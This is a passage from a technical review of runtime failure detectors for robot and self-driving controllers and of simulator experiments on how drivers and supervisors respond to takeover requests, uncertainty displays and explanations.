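Conformal prediction calibrated only on successful runs does not guarantee that failures will be caught. A random number generator that raised alarms in 5 per cent of all runs, successful or failed, would meet the guarantee. One of the scores that Huang and colleagues tried for comparison, the uncertainty of the world model's own predictions, was nearly this bad. With the fixed camera, it raised alarms in 1.2 per cent of successful runs and 1.6 per cent of failed ones. Agia points out that a guarantee on detection would require calibrating on failed runs as well.

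### Unfamiliar images and scattered plans

Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, combine distance from familiar data with uncertainty about the action. Their detector, FIPER, measures the distance with two extra networks that read the controller's image features. One, *g*, has random weights that never change. The other, *f*, learns to copy *g*'s output on successful runs. The copy is good on familiar input and poor elsewhere, so the score for an observation *o* is

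*s*_O = ‖*f*(*o*) − *g*(*o*)‖.

The second score applies to controllers that can generate many different plans from one image. FIPER samples a batch of plans, sorts the planned positions into bins, and adds up the entropy over the steps of the plan to get *s*_A. Entropy works better here than variance. Suppose half the plans pass an obstacle far to the left and half far to the right, at −0.9 and 0.9 on some scale. The variance is 0.81 and the entropy is 1 bit. Plans scattered evenly over ten bins between those points are more worrying, because some go straight into the obstacle. For these plans, the variance falls to 0.33 while the entropy rises to 3.3 bits.

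FIPER adds up each score over a short recent window and raises an alarm only if both sums exceed their thresholds. Römer and colleagues tested it on three simulated tasks (sorting blocks, stacking blocks and pushing a T-shaped object) and two real ones (folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair). They compared it with four earlier detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs that raised no alarm. FIPER averaged 0.78, and the best earlier detector averaged 0.69. FIPER's results ranged from 0.66 for sorting to 0.96 for the chair. For each method, the researchers used the window and threshold type that did best across these same tasks, so the figures are probably slightly too high.

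The figure of 0.78 combines catching 91 per cent of failures with raising false alarms in 35 per cent of successful runs. It comes from a threshold that varies over the course of a run, which the researchers' proof about false alarms does not cover. A type of threshold that the proof does cover caught 72 per cent of failures and raised false alarms in 16 per cent of successful runs. That false-alarm rate is still well above their targets of 1 to 10 per cent, probably because the test runs included altered objects and positions that the calibration runs did not.

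On average, FIPER raised its alarm 30 per cent of the way through the time allowed for the task. Three of the four earlier detectors did so at 34 to 42 per cent, and the fourth was faster but flagged most of the successful runs. These times count from the start of the run, so they do not show how long before the failure the alarm came, which a person taking over would need to know.

### Plans that change from one moment to the next

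Many robot controllers plan a second or so of movement at a time and replan before they have finished it, so successive plans overlap. Zheng, Seenivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewind-IL*, use the mean squared difference between the old and new plans over the steps they share:

*T* = average of (old planned position − new planned position)²

Suppose the old plan puts a gripper at 10, 12 and 14 cm over the next three steps. If the new plan is 10, 12 and 15 cm, *T* is 0.33. If the gripper has just missed its object and the new plan is 10, 7 and 4 cm, *T* is 41.7. The alarm sounds when *T* exceeds a threshold. The robot then returns to an earlier safe position and tries again, which a car on a motorway can't do.

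On six real two-armed tasks, such as putting a hammer in a drawer, the method had a balanced accuracy of 0.95, against 0.78 for the best of four other detectors. On three simulated kitchen tasks it averaged 0.93, against 0.85. One of the four detectors was FIPER, but with only the half that detects unfamiliar images, because the other half needs a controller that can produce several plans from one image. The method did worst on towel folding, where it caught half the failures. Zheng and colleagues don't report how early the alarms came.

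Their threshold is calibrated on single video frames instead of whole runs, with α = 0.001. At 30 frames a second, one frame in 1,000 is one every 33 seconds, so a false alarm in most one-minute runs would still be consistent with the conformal argument. Only 2 per cent of successful runs had one, which is a good result, but it was measured on these tasks and is not guaranteed.

This kind of detector gets little signal from a controller that is consistently wrong. Agia built a similar one, which compares whole distributions of plans and adds up the differences over a run. On tests where robots mostly stalled or drifted without changing their plans, it caught 44 per cent of failures. Adding a vision-language model to judge from video whether the task was advancing raised this to 93 per cent. One such model took 14 seconds on average to answer, twice the longer time budget in the BMW experiment.

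### Judging progress from outside

Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2026), in *Reward-DAgger*, rely on the outside judge alone. A separate model receives the video and the written instruction and estimates progress φ on a scale from 0 to 1. The detector then checks how φ has changed over two windows, using Spearman's rank correlation ρ, which is 1 if progress rises at every step and −1 if it falls at every step. It calls a person if either of these holds:

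- over the last 75 steps, ρ is below −0.9 and φ is at least 0.05 below its peak (something has come undone)
- over the last 225 steps, ρ is below 0 (the robot is stuck)

The minimum drop in the first rule prevents an alarm when progress slips steadily but only from 0.500 to 0.496.

Li and colleagues compared the detector with five others on four simulated household tasks, with 150 runs of each task. At its best setting, its balanced accuracy was at least 0.96 on every task, higher than any other detector's best. To reach 0.95, it needed 30 to 45 per cent of the time allowed, with missed failures counted as alarms at the very end. On four real tasks, the detector used the same settings to signal when a person should step in, and the person's corrections became training data. After two rounds, the robots' unaided success rates had risen by 10 to 20 percentage points.

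The detector does not use the controller's internal state, but several of the detectors it was compared with do. One uses the features in the controller's last layer, and two use the uncertainty in how the controller generates actions. So a machine can have a good failure alarm without any self-report, and in these tests access to the internal state gave no advantage in accuracy. Similarly, the driving study found that internal states added nothing measurable to simpler monitors. The comparison between detectors is not quite even, however, because the progress model had already been trained extensively on other robot data, whereas the detector that uses the last layer was trained on 50 runs.

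An outside judge also has to wait for visible evidence. Li and colleagues call their method reactive and note that a robot may fumble a grasp for several seconds before the alarm. Huang and colleagues measured a similar delay after a failure began, which averaged 0.98 seconds and ranged from 0.07 to 3.44 seconds depending on the kind of failure. This is often soon enough for a robot arm that can stop. But a car heading for a stalled lorry keeps moving along its route until the collision, so a judge that tracks progress would not detect a problem in time. If internal signals are especially useful for handover, it would be because they give earlier warnings, though one rival method that looks for unfamiliar observations remained competitive at some of the earliest alarm settings.

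### One real alarm in 22

Laboratory robots fail often, but cars on the road rarely do. Suppose a car's controller fails on one trip in 1,000, and its detector catches 95 per cent of failures and gives a false alarm on 2 per cent of normal trips. Its balanced accuracy is 0.965, about as good as the best results above. In 100,000 trips:

- 100 trips end in failure, and the detector catches 95 of them
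- 99,900 trips are normal, and the detector gives a false alarm on 1,998 of them

Of 2,093 alarms, 95 are real, or about 1 in 22. Someone who makes 500 trips a year would get 10 false alarms a year and a real failure every two years. The same detector looks very different at other failure rates:

| Trips that fail | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 24 in 25 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 22 |
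| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2,100 |

The failure rate in the first row is close to that of the robots in *Rewind-IL*. Balanced accuracy hides this effect because it weights failures and successes equally, however rare failures are. The table also adds a difficulty to Endsley's automation conundrum, in which overseers pay less attention as engineers improve a controller. Unless the detector improves as fast, overseers also have better grounds for ignoring its alarms.

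If one trip in 1,000 ends in failure, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2 per cent to about 0.095 per cent for half the alarms to be real. A conformal guarantee at that level requires more than 1,000 successful trips, which engineers would have to repeat after any software change that affects the scores. Raising the alarm threshold is an easy way to reduce false alarms, but it also misses more failures. It may be better to make the response to an alarm less disruptive. Twenty-one unnecessary responses for each useful one may be acceptable if the car only slows down a little or the robot pauses, but probably not if each response is an emergency takeover.

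### Reporting competence by factor

An alarm or a percentage doesn't tell a supervisor what kind of problem the machine has. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, propose separate scores in a framework called Factorized Machine Self-Confidence. "Self-confidence" here means a set of statistics about the machine's decision-making. There are five factors, and the researchers work out how to compute two of them:

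| Factor | Question | Method worked out? |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with intent | Did the machine turn the user's request into the right goal? | No |
| Model and data validity | Does its model of the world match what it observes? | No |
| Solver quality | Is its planning method good enough for this task? | Yes |
| Expected outcome | If the model is right, will the results be acceptable? | Yes |
| Past experience | How did it do on similar tasks? | No |

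Their example is a vehicle that delivers doughnuts through a road network while avoiding a pursuer. To compute the expected outcome, software simulates the trip many times and gives each result a value. The user chooses a minimum acceptable value. Let *U* be the average amount by which results exceed it, counting results below it as zero, and *L* the average shortfall, counting results above it as zero. In its simplest form the score is

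*I*_O = (*U* − *L*) / (*U* + *L*),

which runs from −1 (certain to fall short) to 1 (certain to exceed the standard). If a trip is equally likely to end 25 points above the standard or 5 below, then *U* = 12.5, *L* = 2.5 and the score is 0.67.

Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that very different risks can get the same score. A vehicle that gains 1 point on 999 trips in 1,000 and loses 200 points on the other trip also scores 0.67. For a car, that would give a small chance of a serious crash the same score as an even chance of a minor delay. The researchers suggest variants that distinguish such cases, including scoring each type of outcome separately.

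Solver quality compares the vehicle's planner with a slower, trusted one. A network trained on solved examples (341 road networks in the delivery case) predicts what rewards the trusted planner would earn on the new task. The comparison uses the Hellinger distance *H*, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap:

*M* = ± √(difference in average reward / range of possible rewards) × *H*

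The sign is positive if the vehicle's planner earns more reward. A final step converts *M* to a scale from 0 to 2, where 1 means the planners are equally good. The score depends heavily on the range of rewards. In one synthetic comparison, the same two distributions gave a score of 0.667 when rewards ranged over 5 units and 0.002 when they ranged over 0.05.

Software can compute both scores before a trip starts, when the supervisor has minutes instead of seconds to decide whether to send the vehicle. But the method requires an explicit model of states, actions, probabilities and rewards, which an end-to-end driving network doesn't have. Related work has applied the outcome score to learned controllers that can simulate their own future with a world model. If that model is wrong, the simulated trips are wrong too, and the score can be high on a road where the vehicle fails. The model validity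 factor should reveal this, but it is one of the three factors that still lack a method. Experiments with people are also needed to test whether the scores help supervisors.

### Turning an alarm into a stated reason

In some detectors, the rule that triggers an alarm already gives a rough reason for it. In *Reward-DAgger*, one rule indicates that something has come undone and the other that the robot is stuck. Similarly, one of Agia's two monitors detects erratic movement and the other detects lack of progress.

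Failure-mode clustering extends this idea. Engineers collect alarms from past failures and describe each one with a list of numbers, such as its scores on several detectors. A clustering algorithm sorts the alarms into groups so that each alarm lies close to the centre of its group. Someone watches recordings from each group and writes a short label for it. When a new alarm occurs, software finds the nearest centre and displays that group's label.

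The three kinds of needle failure show how this could work. Describe each alarm by three scores from 0 to 1, for disagreement, unfamiliar image and unexpected change, and suppose the centres are:

- "grip insecure": (0.9, 0.2, 0.9)
- "camera view obscured": (0, 1, 1)
- "object has slipped": (0, 0.2, 1)

A new alarm with scores (0.1, 0.9, 1) has squared distances of 1.14, 0.02 and 0.50 from these centres, so the display would show "camera view obscured". A supervisor can read that in about a second and knows what to do.

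Clustering needs recorded failures, which the detectors above were designed to do without, and rare failures provide few examples. Every new alarm has a nearest cluster centre, even if nothing like it has happened before, so the software needs a maximum distance beyond which it displays "cause unknown". The label means only that the alarm resembles earlier ones. Alarms caused by dirt on the lens and by low sun might fall into the same group, and the supervisor would then clean the lens when the cause was low sun. Engineers can test a label by removing the supposed cause in a trial, for instance by cleaning the lens and checking whether the alarm stops.

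## Simulator experiments with drivers who take over

A label such as "camera view obscured" helps at handover only if the driver responds better after reading it. Researchers usually test this in a driving simulator. The simulated car drives itself while the participant plays a game or searches a tablet for a symbol. When something goes wrong, the researchers compare drivers who had a report from the car with drivers who had only a tone or nothing.

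In the experiments below, the researchers, rather than a learned controller, produced the reports. They decided when the car would reach its limit and prepared a matching display or message, which was accurate in most cases. The results therefore show how much a correct report helps a driver. A real controller's report would probably help less, because it would sometimes be late or wrong.

### What counts as a good takeover

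Simulator experiments usually measure takeover time. Liang and colleagues cite an analysis of 520 cases from the literature, whose mean takeover times averaged 2.72 seconds. They calculate an average of 1.14 seconds for 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers. The people in those cars may have been test drivers already watching the road, so the difference may have little to do with simulators.

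Ordinary conditions can change takeover time considerably. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues tabulate, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds to take over in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. A report that shortens takeover time by a quarter of a second has a small effect by comparison.

Drivers can take over quickly but badly, as some did in the BMW experiment when they braked before checking the next lane. Researchers therefore also measure what happens after the takeover. One measure is time to collision, the gap to an obstacle divided by the closing speed. A car 60 metres from a stopped lorry and travelling at 30 metres a second has a time to collision of 2 seconds. The lowest value during the manoeuvre shows how close the driver came to crashing. Liang and colleagues point out that a driver can keep this value high by braking violently, so it needs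 to be read alongside the car's acceleration.

Questionnaires on trust, workload and understanding are the easiest data to collect. Their results often differ from the driving results.

### Displays of the car's uncertainty

Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, tested a symbol of an uncertain face that appeared in the instrument cluster in unclear situations. One group of drivers had the symbol and the other did not, and both groups drove with a more reliable and a less reliable version of the automation. When the automation failed, drivers with the symbol had a longer time to collision. They also seemed more aware of the situation and knew better that the system could fail, yet they trusted the automation more than the other group did.

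Helldin and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment with 59 drivers, using seven bars to show how uncertain the car was. According to *Automation Transparency* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, 2019), drivers who had the bars could spend longer looking away from the road and doing other things, and still took over faster than the control group.

Kunze and colleagues then ran the most detailed of these experiments, with 34 drivers. Their display was a stylised heart that beat faster as fog thickened, with the rate shown as a number. With visibility *v* in metres, the rule was

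heart rate = 50 + 90 × (1,006 − *v*) / 914,

which gives 50 beats a minute in clear air and 140 when drivers could see only 91 metres. The screen also flashed red for half a second whenever the rate rose. After 20 minutes at 70 mph, with the fog at its thickest for the last 40 seconds, a takeover request came 7 seconds before the car would hit a stopped vehicle. The car was then about 219 metres away. If the fog stayed that thick and the driver did not slow down, the stopped vehicle came into view only about 4 seconds after the request.

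| | With heartbeat | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover time | 2.09 s | 2.36 s |
| Lowest time to collision | 2.77 s | 1.64 s |
| Highest sideways acceleration | 1.64 m/s² | 2.45 m/s² |

The difference in takeover time was not statistically significant, but the other two differences were. At a closing speed of 20 metres a second, the extra 1.1 seconds equals 22 metres of distance. Acceleration along the road did not differ significantly, so there is no sign that drivers gained the extra time by braking harder.

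The most likely reason is that they were already watching the road. In the last 40 seconds before the request, drivers with the heartbeat moved about a fifth of their viewing time from the search task to the road. The control group could have seen the same fog through the windscreen, but their gaze hardly changed. Their trust ratings did not vary with visibility either, whereas the heartbeat group's fell as the fog thickened. The heartbeat was useful because it made drivers look up at the road, where they could have got the same information without it.

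The heartbeat display also had drawbacks. Drivers who had it completed fewer search tasks even in clear air, spent 12 per cent of their viewing time before the takeover request looking at it, and reported more effort. They particularly disliked having to keep checking it. Other workload ratings did not differ significantly. Every driver met the fog in the same order, and the result rests on one takeover per driver.

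A display that people can read at a glance might reduce the effort. In *Augmented Reality Displays for Communicating Uncertainty Information in Automated Driving*, Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2018) asked 46 people to sort pictures of possible displays, and changes of hue gave the clearest order. Pilot participants had struggled with the words "uncertainty" and "reliability", so the researchers asked people to sort by urgency instead. That solved a practical problem, but urgency is different from uncertainty, since a car can be very uncertain about a lane marking on an empty road, where nothing is urgent.

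### Giving a reason

Explaining the reason for a takeover has had less effect than displaying uncertainty, at least on anything other than drivers' opinions. In a simulator experiment, half of the 40 drivers received an explanation for each takeover request. All of them went through three takeovers, some with more obvious causes than others. Drivers who got explanations felt that they understood the system and the takeovers better, but they did not accept or trust the system more. Their trust fell after a takeover for roadworks, perhaps because they expected an automated car to manage roadworks.

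Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Why Do I Have to Take Over Control?*, separated the reason from the warning time. Their 23 participants, all in their twenties, played a number game on a tablet while the car approached a construction zone. A beep 15 seconds before the zone always meant "take over". Depending on the condition, participants heard nothing else, a general notice 30 seconds before the zone, an explanation straight after the beep, or an explanation 30 seconds before the zone. They ranked the four from 1 (best) to 4, and rated time pressure on a 20-point scale:

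| Condition | Average rank | Time pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Beep only | 3.61 | 6.57 |
| Early notice | 1.87 | 2.48 |
| Explanation after the beep | 2.83 | 5.53 |
| Early notice with explanation | 1.70 | 5.35 |

Adding an explanation to the early notice made no significant difference to the ranking, so people probably liked the early notice mostly for the extra 15 seconds. Ratings of trust and overall workload did not differ significantly between the four conditions.

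The explanation after the beep could take up almost all the time a participant had to take over. One explanation described a red car that had changed lanes three times, suggested that its driver might be ill or drunk, and told the participant to take over before the construction zone. The English translation is 35 words long and would take 14 seconds to say at 2.5 words a second, and the participant had 15 seconds. One participant said that the beep had made the task clear, but the explanation was so distracting that they forgot to take over.

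An early explanation avoids this, but the car has to identify the reason 30 seconds ahead. Wiehr and colleagues acknowledge that this much warning is unrealistic for sudden events, such as another driver running a red light. Their simulated car could give it because the researchers had scripted the scene.

Colley, Gruler and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the Design of Information Presentation in Take-Over Requests in Automated Vehicles*, measured what people noticed. They showed 225 people online a one-minute video of a car approaching roadworks, with a takeover request 11 seconds before the end. Eight groups of 25 saw different requests, and a ninth saw none. Everyone then answered four factual questions: how many people were on the site, what the speed limit was, whether the car had passed a lorry, and what colour the car in front was. These are the average numbers of correct answers:

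| Content of the request | Visual only | Visual and spoken |
|---|---|---|
| Take over, with a countdown | 1.16 | 1.12 |
| The same, with the reason | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| Distance, speed limit, nearby vehicles | 1.72 | 1.40 |
| The same, with objects highlighted on the road | 1.72 | 1.84 |
| No request | 1.72 | |

People who were told the reason for the takeover noticed no more than people who were told only to take over. They scored lower than people who got no request, though that difference was not significant in pairwise tests. People who saw more specific displays scored higher, but one of the questions asked for the speed limit, which those displays showed. In the visual-only groups, 2 of 25 people who saw the reason knew the limit, compared with 16 of 25 who saw the display with distance and speed limit. That difference of 0.56 correct answers per person accounts for the whole gap between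 the two groups' average scores of 1.16 and 1.72.

By contrast, people who saw a request generally felt better warned and better able to take over than people who saw none, and those with the most specific visual display rated their own awareness significantly higher. The study can't show how anyone would have driven, because participants didn't use a steering wheel. The gap between felt and measured awareness fits Endsley's finding that people judge their own awareness poorly.

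Colley and colleagues also cite a simulator experiment in which drivers actually took over. Adding the alert "Fog" to the takeover request made them more comfortable but slower. In another experiment they cite, some participants waited for a warning sound to end before taking the wheel, which led to a simulated crash. Adding a spoken reason makes the warning longer, so drivers who wait for it to end could take over later.

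There is some evidence that early explanations can improve driving. Wiehr and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers who received an early audio-visual explanation of a suitable manoeuvre responded faster and kept a longer time to collision. That explanation covered what the driver should do next, so it did not have to describe anything inside the controller.

### Whether the driver can check the report

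*Effect of System Capability Verification on Conflict, Trust, and Behavior* (Woide, Colley and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment on whether drivers would let a competent car drive in fog without intervening. The car drove at 100 km/h on a two-lane road with 50 metres of visibility and overtook a slower vehicle four times. At a closing speed of 200 km/h, a driver would see an oncoming car only 0.9 seconds before meeting it. The car could detect traffic through the fog, as participants knew from their instructions, but they could still cancel any overtaking manoeuvre by braking.

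Half of the 28 participants had a screen showing a bird's-eye view of the road and traffic. Some of them regularly met oncoming cars, which they could see on the screen before the cars emerged from the fog. For the others, the opposite lane was always empty, and the screen correctly showed this. The other 14 participants had no bird's-eye view; one group drove with oncoming traffic and one without.

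Drivers who had been able to check the display against oncoming traffic cancelled 5 of 28 manoeuvres (18 per cent), compared with about 68 per cent in the other three groups. Drivers who had the display but no oncoming traffic trusted the car less than drivers who had no display, and felt more in conflict with it. Their display was the same accurate one the first group had, but an empty lane on it could mean either that the road was clear or that the system could not detect oncoming cars.

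Each group had only seven people, and four decisions by the same person are not independent, so these percentages could easily change in a larger experiment. If the result holds, though, it counts against having the car state its reasons. A driver can learn over many trips that the car is right about oncoming traffic, but can't check its reasons for braking in the same way.

### When the report is wrong

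In *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, Taylor, Wang and Jeon (2023) deliberately gave some drivers false information. A small humanoid robot in the car described events and requested takeovers. Everything it told 15 of the drivers was accurate, but for the other 15, one of every three pieces of information about an event was false. Each driver made two trips. On the first, the robot gave the facts and the reasons. On the second, it gave only basic information unless the driver asked for more, which 9 of the 30 never did.

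Drivers with the accurate robot took over 1.54 seconds after the request ended, compared with 2.45 seconds for drivers with the unreliable one. At 120 km/h, a car travels 30 metres in the 0.91 seconds between them. The groups were small, and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from under 0.1 to almost 1.8 seconds. Taylor and colleagues suggest that drivers who had heard false statements spent longer looking for confirmation on the road, which is sensible but uses up the time available for taking over.

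Takeover time did not depend on whether the robot gave the reasons without being asked, although 18 of the 30 drivers preferred that it did. Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the accurate and unreliable robots, even though drivers with the unreliable robot rated it as less accurate. Drivers ignored only 9 of 240 requests. When the robot gave only basic information, drivers who received false information complied less often, but ignoring a request had no consequences because the car avoided the obstacle anyway.

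False reasons may also have made people drive less carefully. Drivers in the unreliable group reached a higher maximum speed after takeover when the robot gave reasons (24.9 metres a second) than when it did not (23.6), though average speeds did not differ. The trip with reasons always came first, so drivers might have slowed down on the second trip, but the accurate group had the same order and did not show the effect.

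The experiment showed that a report with errors is worse than a perfect one, but it had no group that heard only a tone, so it could not show whether a report with errors is worse than no report. An engineer with an imperfect reporting module needs that second comparison. Earlier results on reliability are inconsistent. Taylor and colleagues cite a study in which the sharpest steering followed either reliable automation with detailed information or unreliable automation with little information.

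Wrong explanations can also damage trust in a car that drives well. *What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman and Kirsh, 2024) describes a simulated driving study with 232 passengers that kept the driving identical and varied only the errors in the explanations. Passengers who heard more errors were less comfortable relying on the car and rated its driving ability lower. Average comfort fell from 4.59 with accurate explanations to 3.48 with a low level of error and 2.71 with a high one, according to *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025). Passengers never had to take over, so the study measured only their opinions. It had nearly eight times as many participants as Taylor and colleagues' experiment, which may be why it found an effect on ratings when theirs did not.

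Participants in both experiments evidently noticed the errors. Neither experiment tested the case that worried Jacovi and Goldberg, in which a false explanation sounds right and the driver has no sign that it is wrong.

Another option is to tell drivers how often the car is wrong. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, first asked 315 people to rate outcomes from −10 to 10, assuming that the car's judgement was correct. For a possible collision at a junction, the average ratings were:

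| Driver's choice | Car correctly advises avoiding | Car correctly advises no need to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | 5.57 | 0.25 |
| Do not avoid | −3.96 | 2.77 |

These ratings imply a minimum accuracy for useful advice. Suppose a car that is right with probability *p* advises the driver that there is no need to avoid anything. Following the advice is worth 2.77*p* − 3.96(1 − *p*) on average, and avoiding anyway is worth 0.25*p* + 5.57(1 − *p*). The two are equal at *p* = 0.79, so a driver with these preferences should follow an all-clear from a car that is right 90 per cent of the time but ignore one from a car that is right 60 per cent.

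Zhang and colleagues then gave 54 people such advice in a simulator, truthfully telling them that it was 60, 90 or 99 per cent accurate. People followed the advice more often when it was more accurate, but always at a rate below the stated accuracy. They took about 3.5 seconds on average to decide. In a further experiment, another 54 people received advice that was 90 per cent accurate and had to decide within a time limit. When time was short, they tended to take the cautious option whatever the car advised. Participants in both experiments pressed keys instead of steering, and those in the first never learned whether they had been right. Still, 3.5 seconds is half of a 7-second time budget, and a report has little value if the driver would do the same thing without it.

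### What scripted reports leave out

The experiments differ in what determined the report and how accurate it was:

| Experiment | What determined the report | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Beller and colleagues | Whether the simulated situation was unclear | Matched the situation |
| Kunze and colleagues | Thickness of the simulated fog | True |
| Wiehr and colleagues | A script for each scene | True |
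| Colley and colleagues | A script for one construction site | True |
| Woide and colleagues | Positions of simulated vehicles | True |
| Taylor and colleagues | A script with errors for one group | 100% or 67% |
| Kaufman and Kirsh | Explanations with deliberate errors | Varied |
| Zhang and colleagues | Advice with a preset share of errors | 60%, 90% or 99% |

More recent takeover experiments also script the request. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) and *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), both from Delft University of Technology, each driver took over nine times, and the request came 7 seconds before the car would have reached a collision ahead. In *When Context Dominates* (2026), drivers heard a spoken request when the car reached a predefined place. These designs suit studies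 of how traffic, hazards or a second task affect drivers, but they can't show how drivers respond to a request that comes late or for no reason.

A real controller would probably fall furthest short on timing. The heartbeat display in Kunze and colleagues' experiment reached its maximum 40 seconds before the takeover request. In the driving networks that Jeon and colleagues probed, a coming collision became clearly detectable in the internal state about 1 second before impact. A car could reproduce the heartbeat with a visibility sensor and no access to its controller. But fog in the experiment only stood in for the problems that might make a controller fail. A controller that has learned to ignore stationary vehicles may fail in clear air, and the heartbeat would then stay at 50 beats per minute.

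Every driver in the heartbeat experiment met a real failure within 20 minutes. On the road, failures are rare and most alarms would be false, so drivers might stop looking up when the heartbeat speeds up. A 20-minute experiment is too short to show whether they would.

A better test would connect a real driving network and its failure detector to a simulator, pass the alarms and explanations to drivers unedited, and compare those drivers with a group that hears only a tone. This test would need far more people than these experiments had. If takeover times have a standard deviation of 1.1 seconds, as they did for Taylor and colleagues, an experiment needs about 210 drivers in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 seconds.

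## Experiments with people who supervise autonomous systems

In most of those simulator experiments, participants received a takeover request when they needed to act. A supervisor watching a robot arm, a delivery vehicle or a reactor often has no such signal and has to decide whether to intervene.

In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people who knew how to operate robots by remote control watched a simulated robot learn three tasks, and took control whenever they thought it necessary. Over about 2,000 attempts, they tended to step in when the robot had stopped making progress. The researchers scored each action against a fully trained controller, and found that the person's action was better than the robot's in only 52 to 70 per cent of corrections.

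People may also step in later to help a less capable robot, even though it needs more help. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) based several predictions on the idea that people correct a robot less when they trust it more, but found strong evidence for the opposite. The paper suggests that people expect a lot from a capable robot and step in at the first sign of trouble, but give a poor one the benefit of the doubt until it is clearly about to fail.

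### When a takeover is worth its cost

Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025) formally model the supervisor's choice in *Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*. At each step, the supervisor sees the current situation and either lets the controller continue or takes over for *h* steps at a cost *c*. Never taking over risks leaving a dangerous controller running, but taking over constantly makes the automation of little use.

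A simplified version shows what the supervisor needs to know. Let *p* be the probability that the controller is about to fail, and *L* the loss if it does. If a takeover always prevents the failure, it is worthwhile when

*pL* > *c*, or *p* > *c*/*L*.

If a failure is 20 times as bad as a takeover, the supervisor should step in whenever *p* is above 5 per cent. The alarm in the earlier example is real 1 time in 22, which makes *p* 4.5 per cent, so the supervisor could reasonably ignore it. If takeovers prevent only 60 per cent of failures, the threshold rises to 8.3 per cent. For a motorway crash, *L* is so large that even a weak alarm could justify a takeover, if the takeover itself is safe.

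The supervisor can't know *p* without knowing how the controller behaves. Menkes and colleagues doubt that people could take in an explanation of each situation as it arises and decide immediately, so they propose showing the supervisor examples of the controller's behaviour beforehand.

### Choosing the examples

Their software records many drives and looks for a small set that teaches the controller's habits. To score a candidate set *S*, it trains a simple model on the drives in *S* and tests how well the model predicts the controller's actions in *N* other recorded situations:

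score(*S*) = (1/*N*) Σ log *P*(controller's action | situation)

If the model always gives the controller's real action a probability of 0.8, the score is −0.22. At 0.5 it is −0.69, which is worse. Menkes and colleagues hope that examples from which a model can learn the controller's behaviour will also teach that behaviour to a person.

One experiment tested 160 people using a simulated motorway. The controller drove well in three of the four lanes, but in the leftmost lane it used a crude rule that only accelerated or only slowed down. Participants watched five drives from either a high-scoring or a low-scoring set. They then saw ten pairs of paused scenes and chose the scene in each pair where they would take over. Five of the pairs had a correct answer, and people who had watched the high-scoring set did significantly better on them (*p* = 0.02).

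The experiment couldn't show whether participants would take over too often, too late or not at all, because they had to pick one scene from each pair. The cost *c* did not affect their choice. A fault confined to one lane is also much easier to learn than most neural network faults.

Menkes and colleagues point out that a car changing lanes for no reason on an empty road hardly matters to a supervisor, however common empty roads are in the recordings. But the score they tested is an average over recorded driving, so it rewards a set for predicting what happens on empty roads. Averaging caused the same problem with the simplified copy that matched a controller in 99.9 per cent of states but failed in every handover state.

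Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, choose examples by how much the action matters. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the future reward that the controller predicts for action *a* in situation *s*. A situation is critical if

highest *Q*(*s*, *a*) − average *Q*(*s*, *a*) > *t*,

where *t* is a threshold. Suppose that on an empty road the predicted rewards for keeping speed, slowing and accelerating are 10, 10 and 9. The difference between the highest and the average is 0.33. If the lorry ahead brakes hard, the values might be −50 for keeping speed, 10 for slowing and −80 for accelerating, and the difference is 50.

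Since the values come from the controller, the list is a kind of self-report about where it treats the choice of action as important. A supervisor can reject a controller whose list shows a wrong action. The supervisor should also be ready to take over in any situation that seems critical but resembles nothing on the list, such as when a pedestrian crosses the road away from a marked crossing.

People made little use of omissions when judging a controller from a list of critical situations. In the first experiment, 72 people judged a controller for the video game Pong. Most of them saw a list that the researchers had written by hand, with at most one error. A wrong action on the list clearly lowered trust, but a missing critical situation did not. The omission increased people's willingness to take over only slightly, by an amount that could easily be due to chance. Almost half of those who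 saw a flawless list still chose to take over in a critical situation that the controller could handle.

The second experiment used two trained driving networks and 60 participants. One network crashed about every 700 time steps. The other, which had less training, crashed about every 640 and failed in a few simple traffic situations. Each participant saw either ten critical situations, ten random ones or a minute of continuous driving. Only those who saw critical situations were significantly more willing to take over from the worse network than from the better one. They were also less inclined than the other groups to take over from either network.

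This experiment is good evidence that a few well-chosen examples can help people compare controllers. It is weaker evidence about handover, because the comparison combined seven critical scenes, including some that the worse network could manage. Participants may have trusted that network less in general without knowing where it would fail. They also rated paused scenes and never took the wheel.

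A supervisor's knowledge of a controller can go out of date when engineers update the software. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) tested ways of showing people how a controller had changed and recommends explanations that compare the old and new versions. It also found a trade-off between how satisfied people were with an explanation and how good their decisions were.

### Stating confidence before a run

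A robot can also give its supervisor a forecast of how well it will do the task ahead. *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) tested such forecasts online with 155 people. Each participant had to get a simulated robot across a grid with hidden craters, and could drive it, let it drive itself or abort the task. Before some tasks, participants saw a sentence such as "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal".

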